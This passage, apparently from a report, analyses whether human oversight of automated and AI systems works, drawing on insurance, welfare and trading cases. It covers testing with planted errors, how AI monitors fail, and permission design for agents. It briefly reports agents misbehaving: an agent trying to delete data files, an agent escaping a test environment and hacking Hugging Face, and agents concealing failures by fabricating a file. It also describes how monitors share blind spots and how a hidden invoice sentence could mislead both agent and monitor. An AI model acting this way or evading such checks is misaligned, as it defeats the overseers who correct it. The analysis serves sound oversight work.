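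The evidence on detection rates supports Green's first point. The second is harder to test, because that requires knowing what a government would have done if it couldn't promise human oversight. Robodebt doesn't fit the second point well, since the government went ahead without promising that a person would check each debt. The point applies better where an organisation uses the promise to answer its critics, as UnitedHealthcare did when it told the Senate that people made all final denials.

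Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told US supervisors in August 2026 that when he asks insurers about AI governance, their most consistent reply is that a human is in the loop. Asked whether written procedures were beginning to appear, he said that most of the information came from conversations and that he had not seen much documentation, according to NAIC's draft minutes. AM Best has no formal process for collecting these documents, so some insurers may have good procedures that they haven't shown it. But the reply is weak evidence of effective oversight, because Cigna could have said the same about PxDx, where a doctor signed every denial.

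In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person closest to an automated system with a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by collapsing in a crash. After an accident, this person can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when its speed readings failed, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, which automation had left them little chance to practise. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

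This doesn't always happen. The SEC charged Knight and didn't name the technician who missed a server, and the Royal Commission directed its harshest criticism at ministers and senior officials. Both investigators had the time and legal powers to look beyond the nearest person. The Cigna case is closer to Elish's pattern. Other people had designed the process, but the doctors' names were on the denial letters, and ProPublica published several of them. Most errors never receive a formal investigation. If the home insurer wrongly denies a claim, a manager will probably open the log, find the name of the adjuster who approved the denial and look no further.

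### When a written duty has worked

Written duties can still identify someone who has to answer for a decision, provide evidence for a court and give the affected person grounds for an appeal. All of these have happened in the four cases, though usually after the damage was done.

In the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrode them, but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's own coverage documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so patients could argue that using an algorithm broke the contract. UnitedHealth also argued that the work of its internal AI Review Board was irrelevant to the lawsuit, but the court ordered the company to produce the board's records on nH Predict and name its members. The records of a committee set up to reassure people can therefore become evidence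 of what the company knew.

The wording of patients' plans also mattered in the Cigna case. By Cigna's account, the judge dismissed the claim for benefits because the patients couldn't identify anything in their plans that ruled out a system like PxDx. A claim based on a California law that reserves decisions on medical necessity for licensed physicians went forward, as did a claim that Cigna had breached its general duty to act in its members' interests. Patients can therefore sue without pointing to a specific promise, but having one gives them something definite to prove.

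Robodebt is the clearest example of a legal duty that eventually worked. The law required an official to be satisfied, on evidence, that a person owed a debt. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in several cases that averaged income wasn't enough. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal didn't publish these decisions, few people knew they could make the same argument. Deanna Amato then challenged a debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that it was invalid. Enforcing the duty took a court case with public consequences, after which the scheme ended and people got their money back.

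Naming a responsible person has a weaker record. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate that the Market Access Rule requires. The certificate confirmed only that Knight had "processes" for complying, not that its controls complied, and the chief executive didn't notice the error. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake. Knight had been breaking the rule since July 2011, and none of these signatures led anyone to discover that the $2 million limit wasn't connected to anything. The duty to certify did give the SEC grounds to punish Knight afterwards and to require an outside review.

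Appeals can work well for the people who make them. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent of the denials of nursing facility admission that patients or their doctors appealed, according to federal inspectors' figures cited in the senators' letter. About 80 percent of appeals against prior authorisation denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans also succeed, ProPublica reported when a congressional committee began looking into PxDx. A physician insured by Cigna lost a first appeal over a $350 blood test but won when an independent doctor reviewed the file, seven months after the test.

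Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal a PxDx denial. If people with a wrongful denial are no more likely to appeal than anyone else, 95 percent of wrongful denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded. High reversal rates show that the insurer could have reached a different answer by reviewing the case again, which it could do for a sample of denials without waiting for complaints. They don't show that most denials are wrong, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal and can send in new evidence.

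A duty is also more useful if someone can prove that the organisation broke it. Suppose the home insurer's policy promises that an adjuster will read the invoice and look at the photographs before denying any claim. If the log shows that nobody opened the photographs of the ceiling, the homeowner has a good case. A breach would be much harder to prove if the insurer had promised only to keep "a human in the loop", because it could point to the adjuster's click.

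## How can an organisation or an examiner test whether oversight works?

An adjuster's click in the log proves that someone approved the denial, but not that the adjuster would have noticed a mistake or that a refusal would have stopped the denial. An organisation therefore has to test both whether its software enforces the limits and whether its reviewers improve the decisions, because it can succeed at one and fail at the other. Knight Capital's staff saw the positions growing, but no software enforced the limit. At Cigna, the denials did reach a doctor, and the dispute is about what the doctors' review added.

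### Testing the limit

The easiest test is to replay the log. An examiner takes every payment decision from the last quarter, applies the rule table to the recorded facts and compares the result with what the system did. This only works with the version of the table in force when each decision was made. If version 11 allowed automatic payments of up to $1,500, a $1,400 payment from that period was correct, even though version 12 would have sent it to an adjuster. The examiner should also write the replay program from scratch, because a copy of the insurer's code would repeat its bugs.

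A replay covers only the decisions in the log, so the examiner also needs the bank's statement. If the bank made 12,483 payments to customers and the log contains 12,480, three payments went out some other way.

Past claims may never have come close to a particular threshold, so the examiner can submit invented claims on either side of each threshold. The table gives examples for version 12 of the insurer's rules. Unless otherwise noted, each request is for full payment to the registered account, with an estimated error of 1 percent and no earlier payments that day.

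| Test request | Correct outcome | Fault that another outcome could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| $1,250.00 | Execute | "Up to" programmed as "below" |
| $1,250.01 | Claims adjuster | Rounding to whole dollars |
| $1,000, estimated error 2.1% | Claims adjuster | Rounding to whole percentages |
| $1,000, no error estimate | Hold | Missing data treated as zero |
| Three simultaneous requests for $900 to one payee | Execute two, refer one | Daily total updated too late |
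| $5,000.01, same adjuster signs twice | Wait for a senior adjuster | Signatures counted without checking who signed |

The insurer needs to run these tests on every server. Someone who tested one of Knight's eight servers at random would have had a seven in eight chance of missing the faulty one. The insurer also needs to repeat the tests after changes. According to NAIC, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told US supervisors in August 2026 that revalidation triggers mean deciding in advance which kinds of change call for another review or test. A new version of the rule table should be one of those changes.

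All these requests go through the enforcement point. To check whether the agent could get around it, a tester can take the agent's credentials and try to pay $10 by calling the payment service directly, emailing the bank or using a second agent with wider permissions. The payment service has to reject the attempt whatever the agent does. Asking the agent to break the rules and seeing whether it declines isn't enough, because it might respond differently tomorrow.

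The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft also recommends red-teaming, a structured search for weaknesses, which can include how agents interact with one another before and after launch. This kind of testing can reveal serious problems, such as the attempt by the life insurer's agent to delete data files. The test environment also needs secure limits. The Express Tribune reported that an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

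### Rehearsing the stop

An insurer should rehearse stopping the system and measure the time from the order to stop until the last payment leaves. If the system pays 17,000 claims a day automatically, it makes about 12 payments a minute, so a ten-minute delay lets through about 120 more. Staff then restore the previous version of the software, repeat the threshold tests and find out what happened to half-finished requests. This rollback needs practice too, because a hurried one can spread the fault, as Knight's did.

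The rehearsal should continue long enough to show whether people can do the work without the AI. In a response to the Board's consultation, AI Standards Lab pointed out that, under the draft, firms are expected to be able to provide a service manually during a disruption, although using AI may erode the skills they would need. A firm may also have too few people. The insurer with 20,000 claims a day needed 50 adjusters to review the 15 percent that its rule referred. With the AI off, it would need about 333, even if settling a claim from scratch took no longer than reviewing one, so it is better to decide beforehand which claims would wait.

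### Why approval rates mislead

Suppose 3 percent of the AI's proposals are wrong and an adjuster approves 97 percent of all proposals. The adjuster may have caught every error or may have refused proposals at random. The table shows what four adjusters would do with 1,000 proposals, assuming that every refusal reverses the decision.

| Adjuster | Approval rate | Wrong proposals caught | Correct proposals refused | Wrong decisions afterwards |
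|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 97% | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful but fallible | 97% | 24 | 6 | 12 |
| Refuses at random | 97% | About 1 | About 29 | About 58 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 30 |

An adjuster who refuses at random is worse than one who approves everything, but a manager who looked only at approval rates would probably worry more about the second.

The approval rate does limit how many errors a reviewer can have caught. An adjuster who approves 99.5 percent of proposals refuses only 5 in 1,000, so they can't have caught more than 5 of the 30 errors. To use this limit, the insurer needs an independent estimate of how often the AI is wrong.

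The last column comes closest to showing whether the human adds anything. Participants in Langer and colleagues' seminar also proposed comparing an AI system's performance with and without oversight. This is difficult because someone has to establish the right answer for every claim. At an error rate of 3 percent, finding 60 natural errors would mean deciding about 2,000 claims again from the full file.

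### Planting errors

An insurer can avoid most of that work by planting known errors. Suppose it mixes 60 wrong proposals into the adjusters' normal work and they catch 45, a detection rate of 75 percent. The standard error is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 / 60, or about 5.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 64 to 86 percent. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 63 to 84 percent.

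The 80 percent assumed in the payment limit is inside that interval, so the test gives no reason to reject it. With a review cost of $20 and an error probability of 2 percent, the interval corresponds to payment limits from about $1,190 to $1,590. For a more exact figure, the insurer could plant 240 errors. If 180 of them were caught, the interval would narrow to about 69 to 80 percent.

Sixty errors are too few to judge individual adjusters. If 12 adjusters each receive five errors, one with a true detection rate of 75 percent has about a 10 percent chance of catching two or fewer. If all 12 have that detection rate, there is a 73 percent chance that at least one will catch two or fewer.

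The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones so that the result applies to ordinary work. Testers can take mistakes from earlier audits, such as the summary without the plumber's note, and put them into invented claims. Planted errors should also be rare, as real ones are, because rarity affects detection. At an error rate of 3 percent, an adjuster who reviews 300 claims a week sees about nine real errors. One planted error a week raises that to about ten, and at that pace 12 adjusters would complete the test in five weeks.

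Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code was a planted-error test in which a missed error did no damage. An insurer can get the same protection by marking the invented claims so that its enforcement point blocks their payment, whatever the adjuster decides. The adjuster must not be able to see the marker, and the agent must not be able to set it.

### The costs and ethics of planting errors

Reviewing 60 planted claims at $20 each costs $1,200, and experts must also spend time writing them. The reviews take up six hours of adjusters' time while real customers wait. The test is easy to justify for routine claims but harder to justify where patients need urgent treatment. A hospital or health insurer could run it in separate sessions instead, though reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual.

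Nobody should plant an error in a real customer's claim. If the adjuster missed the error and another safeguard failed, the insurer could wrongly deny the claim.

The test also deceives employees. It seems fair to tell them beforehand that some claims are invented, without revealing which. Airports similarly show X-ray screeners images of fictional weapons in passengers' bags. The warning may make adjusters more alert than usual and so improve the result, but if the insurer keeps planting errors permanently, the extra alertness is a benefit. Punishing adjusters over the results would be a mistake, because it would give them a reason to warn each other about suspicious files or refuse any doubtful claim. The results are more useful for checking whether a new screen or a smaller workload helps.

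### Review time, overrides and independent decisions

Review times can expose reviews that are too short to be genuine, but a long review may only mean that the adjuster left the file open while doing something else. How review time varies from claim to claim is more informative than the average. An adjuster who spends 40 seconds on every file, whether it has two pages or thirty, is probably not reading the files.

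An insurer can also check how many overrides were right by having experts settle a sample of the overridden claims without knowing which figure came from the AI and which from the adjuster. In the approval-rate example, 24 of the fallible adjuster's 30 overrides were right, compared with about one of the random refuser's 30. This measure easily distinguishes the two adjusters, but it leaves out the errors they approved. Relying on appeals instead would bias the sample, because customers rarely appeal against an overpayment.

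To measure the AI's influence, the insurer can hide its answer on a random selection of claims until the adjuster has decided. Suppose adjusters come within $50 of the AI's figure on 440 of 500 claims when they can't see it, and on 490 of another 500 when they can. Agreement rises from 88 to 98 percent, and chance could account for only about three points of that rise, so seeing the AI's figure clearly affects what adjusters decide. To find out whether this does harm, the insurer can make the same comparison on just the claims where the AI was wrong, as the Nottingham study did for cancers that the AI had missed.

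People can improve any of these numbers without improving the oversight, especially if their pay depends on them.

| Measure | How to game it | How to make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Hand over only selected decisions | Compare the log with the bank's statement |
| Approval rate | Refuse a few proposals at random | Have experts judge a sample of refusals |
| Planted errors caught | Refuse everything doubtful | Count refusals of correct proposals too |
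| Review time | Leave the file open | Record which documents the adjuster opened, and compare long and short files |
| Share of overrides that were right | Override only glaring errors | Plant errors of varying difficulty |
| Agreement without seeing the AI's answer | Look up the answer elsewhere | Keep the answer out of every system the adjuster can use until the decision is final |

### What supervisors ask for

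The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends that firms assess whether their overseers are effective. For AI agents, it suggests investigating people who consistently approve recommendations without modification, which it calls rubber-stamping, and overrides that suggest "pervasive misalignment". Neither pattern proves there is a problem. Constant approval may be right if the AI is very accurate, and planting errors among its recommendations would help show whether reviewers are checking them. If adjusters override 40 percent of the AI's proposals for water damage, for example, experts can judge a sample of those overrides. If most are right, the AI shouldn't be recommending payments for water damage. If not, the adjusters may need training, or may distrust the system for no good reason.

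Imsirovic told supervisors that a company should be able to show an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. This request is useful because a company with purely nominal oversight may have no example to show, but a large insurer can easily find one. If its adjusters review 750,000 proposals a year, of which 3 percent are wrong, and refuse 3 percent at random, they will still refuse about 675 wrong ones. An examiner would learn more by asking for a list of every override and choosing cases from it at random.

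Imsirovic also wanted to see what the company did after monitoring found a problem, such as changing a threshold, restricting the model or adding human review. Imsirovic considers a dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to a change. For agents, the evidence should be more concrete and include tested permissions, logs that let the company reconstruct the agent's actions, and a kill switch that returns the process to a safe state.

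The date of a record matters too. Monitaur's *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* argues that experienced examiners give more weight to dated approval logs and test results than to documents assembled for an examination. Monitaur sells software that keeps such records, but the argument is sound because records made before an examiner asks questions cannot be tailored to them.

Supervisors have begun to publish what they find, but their findings don't always measure oversight. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October, with examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from its supervisory work. The publication aims to help firms apply existing rules to AI, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that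 the FCA had detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms, and that lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement as a result. That figure covers failings in the use of AI generally, so it doesn't show how many firms have reviewers who miss errors.

In the US, Nathan Houdek, the Wisconsin commissioner who chairs NAIC's working group, reported in August on how the states had run the group's pilot. His update did not cover how well any insurer's oversight had worked.

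## How can people oversee AI agents that take too many actions to approve?

An adjuster can check a proposed payment in six minutes, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps before it proposes one. Some steps only gather information, some make suggestions to an adjuster, and others, such as sending a letter to the plumber, take effect at once. One task can therefore involve support, augmentation and automation. The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft warns that an agent can make an error at any step, and that errors can be very difficult to detect as they happen.

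Suppose agents take 300 steps on each of the insurer's 20,000 claims a day, or six million steps. At ten seconds per step, approving them all would take almost 2,800 people working six hours a day. If no one checks the steps and one in 10,000 contains a serious mistake, 600 serious mistakes will go through each day.

A task can also go wrong when every step looks harmless. Suppose an insurer's AI agent writes to a homeowner asking for a photograph to support a claim, sets a 14-day deadline, marks the claim inactive when no reply arrives, and later closes it with other inactive claims. If the letter went to an old address, the insurer has in effect denied the claim. The rule that sends denials to an adjuster did not apply, because the agent never proposed a denial.

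### More tools that act

A tool is a function that an agent can call, for example to search a database or send an email. In *How are AI agents used?*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) studied 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. They came from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein divided them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that change something outside the agent.

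Tools that act grew from 27 to 65 percent of usage over the 16 months. Most tools were for software development, but the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein found a trend towards cryptocurrency payments, which are harder to reverse than ordinary ones.

These figures are better evidence of what agents could do than of what they did. Stein estimated usage from download counts, which were available for only about a fifth of the servers, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. Nobody knows how often agents called those tools. The study also leaves out private tools, such as an insurer's own connection to its bank. A language model sorted the tools into the three types, and human checkers agreed with it 81 percent of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain. The increase is so large that these problems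 probably don't explain all of it.

Some large firms are more cautious. JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, has described plans to deploy agents that run for hours, but said that agents that run longer than that were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

### Setting boundaries and letting AI monitor AI

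The Board's draft accepts that people can't monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. For highly autonomous systems, it suggests human-in-command oversight, in which people set the boundaries, and it says AI may have to do some of the monitoring. The Asian Banker reports that some securities regulators are already experimenting with AI that assesses other AI.

To make monitoring possible, the Board suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each autonomous decision, the tools and data it used, and the outcome, including the agent's criteria for success. It recommends watching closely for access that goes beyond the task. For example, an agent that opens 300 customers' records to settle one ceiling claim should set off an alert, even if it has permission to read each record.

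One of the Board's case studies is a large international bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day, including card payments and activity in its digital services. Its agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules for detecting them. Fraud analysts must review and approve every rule before the bank uses it. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and it helped cut fraud losses by more than 20 percent in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with the same period a year earlier.

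The Asian Banker notes that this is the most hands-on form of oversight in the Board's list. It is manageable because the analysts approve rules rather than individual transactions. Each rule may apply to millions of payments, so the analysts are in effect setting boundaries. A bad rule could also block thousands of honest customers, so each rule deserves much more review time than a single payment would. The Board doesn't report how many rules the analysts rejected, so it is unclear how well their review works.

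GFMA, whose members include large banks, objected to any wording in the Board's guidance that could require human oversight in every case. It argued that for lower-risk uses, automated controls, alerts and comparisons with other models may be effective and easier to sustain than manual reviews that add nothing. It also wanted the Board to judge oversight by its effect, not by whether a review step exists. Its members would save money if they needed fewer reviewers, but the low detection rates in experiments support its argument. Judging oversight by its effect also means that a firm that replaces a reviewer with an AI monitor needs to measure what the monitor misses.

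### How much a second check adds

In Anthropic's Claude Code trial, an automated monitor caught 89 percent of dangerous commands and people caught 13.6 percent. If the two fail independently, adding a person to the monitor makes little difference, reducing the share of dangerous commands missed from 11 percent to about 9.5 percent (0.11 × 0.864).

The trial's results also suggest that people's mistakes and the monitor's were not independent. The monitor allowed 116 dangerous commands. If the mistakes had been unrelated, people would have refused about 16 of these, but they refused only 6. Both checks therefore missed 10.4 percent of the dangerous commands instead of the expected 9.5 percent, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Some commands probably looked harmless to both.

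Two monitors that each miss 11 percent of dangerous actions would together miss only 1.2 percent if they failed independently. But suppose they use the same model, and 8 percent of dangerous actions always get past it. Together they would then miss about 8.1 percent, assuming their other misses are independent, and adding more copies could not reduce that below 8 percent.

Blind spots shared by an agent and its monitor are a realistic concern because many agents run on the same few models. Stein warns that an alignment failure in a widely used model would spread to every agent built on it. A monitor built on that model could have the same fault, and a sentence hidden in an invoice might mislead both. A monitor that uses another developer's model, or one that never sees the invoice, is less likely to fail in the same way. Ordinary software that compares an account number with the insurer's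 records is safer still, because it doesn't interpret the invoice.

Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose one catches 89 percent of the 600 serious mistakes a day but also flags 1 percent of the harmless steps. It would produce about 60,000 alerts a day, and fewer than 1 in 100 would point to a serious mistake. Reviewing them at a minute each would take about 1,000 hours a day, and the reviewers would face the same long series of mostly harmless requests as the Claude Code testers. A better design would have the monitor block a doubtful step, let the agent try another way, and involve a person only when the agent can't continue.

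The Board's draft says that firms and individuals retain ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring, so someone still has to answer for what the monitor misses. It would be unfair to blame an adjuster who never saw the step, and better to blame the manager who approved the agent's permissions and the monitor's settings, because the manager could have changed both.

GFMA asked the Board to recognise that financial firms can't control every risk in the AI supply chain alone and may lack the bargaining power to get protective terms from AI developers. This is a good reason to give developers some of the responsibility. But the homeowner whose claim was wrongly closed has a contract only with the insurer, so the insurer has to correct the mistake, whether or not it can recover the cost from the developer.

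### Supporting the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents add to the problem of too many actions by wearing down the people who supervise them. Users have to pursue their own task while approving the agent's steps, following its plan and anticipating what could go wrong. Over time they pay less attention and get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge, an effect Mitchell and colleagues describe as "oversight degrades the overseer". They want developers to treat overseers' needs as no less important than the agent's capabilities.

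Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer treats the approval as evidence that the plan was good. Training on such approvals then leads the agent to write more confident plans that are easier to skim, and users scrutinize those even less. The researchers present this loop as a risk and have not observed it, but they cite research showing that users prefer models that agree with them and that agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by fabricating a file.

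Their proposals fall into six groups. The first three in the table mainly concern the design of the system and its checks, and the last three concern how the employer organises the work.

| Group | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Have overseers record their own view before they see the agent's. Let them choose whether to see the AI's output at all. At important moments, ask what assumption an approval rests on, or offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. |
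| Decision design | Specify which actions need approval. Present related actions together as one set of changes. Have software check whatever needs no judgement. |
| Behavioural monitoring | Track review times, disagreement and requests for evidence. Plant known errors. Compare the agent's account of its work with the log of its actions. |
| Training and exercises | Have overseers regularly do the task without AI. Teach them which errors to expect and how to notice that their attention is fading. |
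| Workload and scheduling | Enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and divide long-running or high-stakes oversight into shifts. |
| Role design | Choose overseers who know the subject and don't benefit from an approval. Remove output targets that discourage scrutiny, and reward good oversight. |

Showing related actions together is especially useful for work with many steps. An adjuster who approved the letter, the deadline, the inactive status and the closure separately might not notice that they amounted to a denial. A screen showing that an $1,800 claim had gone from open to closed with nothing paid would make this much clearer. Ordinary software should compile that screen from the log, because the agent's summary might leave out a failure.

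Two of the monitoring ideas are new. One is to check whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, since those who no longer ask questions have probably stopped reviewing. The other is to check whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires, which could be an early sign of the feedback loop. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse the data to judge performance.

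They also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. This is their least convincing reply, because much of their evidence of decline in people who use agents comes from self-reports, and the studies of lost skill in colonoscopy disagree.

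Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations would help but not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong, users rarely study them closely, and no interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long session. The radiology experiment supports their view, since readers who were given heatmaps as explanations still accepted many altered suggestions. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody has demonstrated AI aligned well enough to make oversight unnecessary, and that training on the ratings of inattentive users could make matters worse.

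The main weakness of the proposals is the time they take. A 30-second question before each of the insurer's six million daily steps would take 50,000 hours a day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who supervise software agents, also notes that new aids for overseers can involve trade-offs between understanding the system and extra workload. Friction is therefore practical only for a small number of decisions. Mitchell and colleagues call expert attention a scarce resource, so their approach is compatible with letting software handle the other decisions.

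### Permission by type of action

A practical middle course is to let the agent take most steps freely and reserve people's attention for a short list. Surapani and colleagues recommend deciding permission for each action when the agent calls a tool, instead of granting broad trust at the start of the task. The enforcement point can do this without a person in most cases. The insurer's permissions might look like this:

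| Action | Permission | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| Read the assigned claim and policy | Agent acts alone | Software flags unusual access |
| Draft a letter or repair estimate | Agent acts alone | None until somebody uses the draft |
| Update a claim note | Agent acts alone, and software keeps the old version | Staff review a sample |
| Make a payment within the automatic limits | Agent acts alone | Adjusters settle a sample again |
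| Deny a claim, or close one without full payment | Adjuster approves | Testers plant errors |
| Change bank details or delete records | Software refuses | Staff investigate attempts |

The insurer can reverse an action only if it has kept what is needed to undo the action and notices the mistake in time. It can restore an old note years later, but a corrected letter may arrive too late to help the homeowner. The insurer should therefore classify an action by how easily it can undo the consequences, not just the database entry.

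The short list should include results as well as actions. Because closing an unpaid claim always needs an adjuster's approval, the agent can't deny the homeowner's claim through a series of routine steps. Listing results works only for harmful results that the insurer has thought of. Limits on how many records an agent may open or messages it may send per task can reduce the harm from some of the others.

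Permission by type also requires narrow tools. An enforcement point can easily check a request to pay $900 to a named account, but predicting the effect of a mouse click in a web browser is much harder. In Stein's data, general-purpose tools, such as browser controllers, rose from 41 to 50 percent of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads included the ability to act. An insurer that gives its agent a browser logged in to the claims system also gives it every permission the account has.

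GFMA supports basing controls on what each agent can do. It argues that approval before launch isn't enough, because an agent's effective capabilities may change afterwards. It wants firms to monitor running agents continuously and to be able to audit multi-step work. In these audits, staff should review whole tasks, because a sample of single steps would probably miss the wrongly closed claim.

Samples need to be fairly large to catch rare failures. If 1 task in 200 ends badly, a random sample of 100 has only a 39 percent chance of including such a task. The insurer would need a sample of about 600 for a 95 percent chance, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the problem. Sampling also finds mistakes only after they happen, so it suits actions whose consequences the insurer can repair.

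### Lowering an agent's authority

Sampling results can trigger a change in how much an agent may do next. The Board's draft suggests such triggers but sets no numbers, so each firm has to choose its own.

Suppose adjusters reassess 200 of the automatically paid claims each week without seeing the agent's figures. At the expected error rate of 2 percent, they should find about four mistakes. The insurer could decide that if they find nine or more, it will lower the automatic limit from $1,250 to $500, the correct limit for an error rate of 5 percent. If the true rate is still 2 percent, chance alone will cause the insurer to lower the limit about once a year. If the rate has risen to 5 percent, there is a 67 percent chance that the insurer will lower the limit in the first week and an 89 percent chance that it will do so within two.

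A trigger of seven mistakes would react faster, with an 88 percent chance of going off in the first week, but would cause a false alarm about every nine weeks. This trigger may be worthwhile if wrong payments are costly and the insurer has spare adjusters. With either trigger, people working from the full file should count the mistakes, because an AI monitor with the same blind spot as the agent would miss them.

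Some events justify an immediate response. If the agent tries to change a customer's bank details, software can withdraw its permission to make payments until someone investigates. The agent could still read files and prepare claims for an adjuster in the meantime. Software can lower the agent's authority automatically, but a person should restore it only after finding the cause, because a good week might just mean that few difficult claims came in.

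The insurer also needs enough people to take over the work. If it normally pays 17,000 claims a day automatically and 30 percent of them are between $500 and $1,250, the lower limit sends 5,100 more claims a day to adjusters. At six minutes each, that is work for 85 people. An insurer without them will have to delay payments or rush the reviews. If most of the mistakes involve water damage, the insurer can lower the limit for those claims alone.
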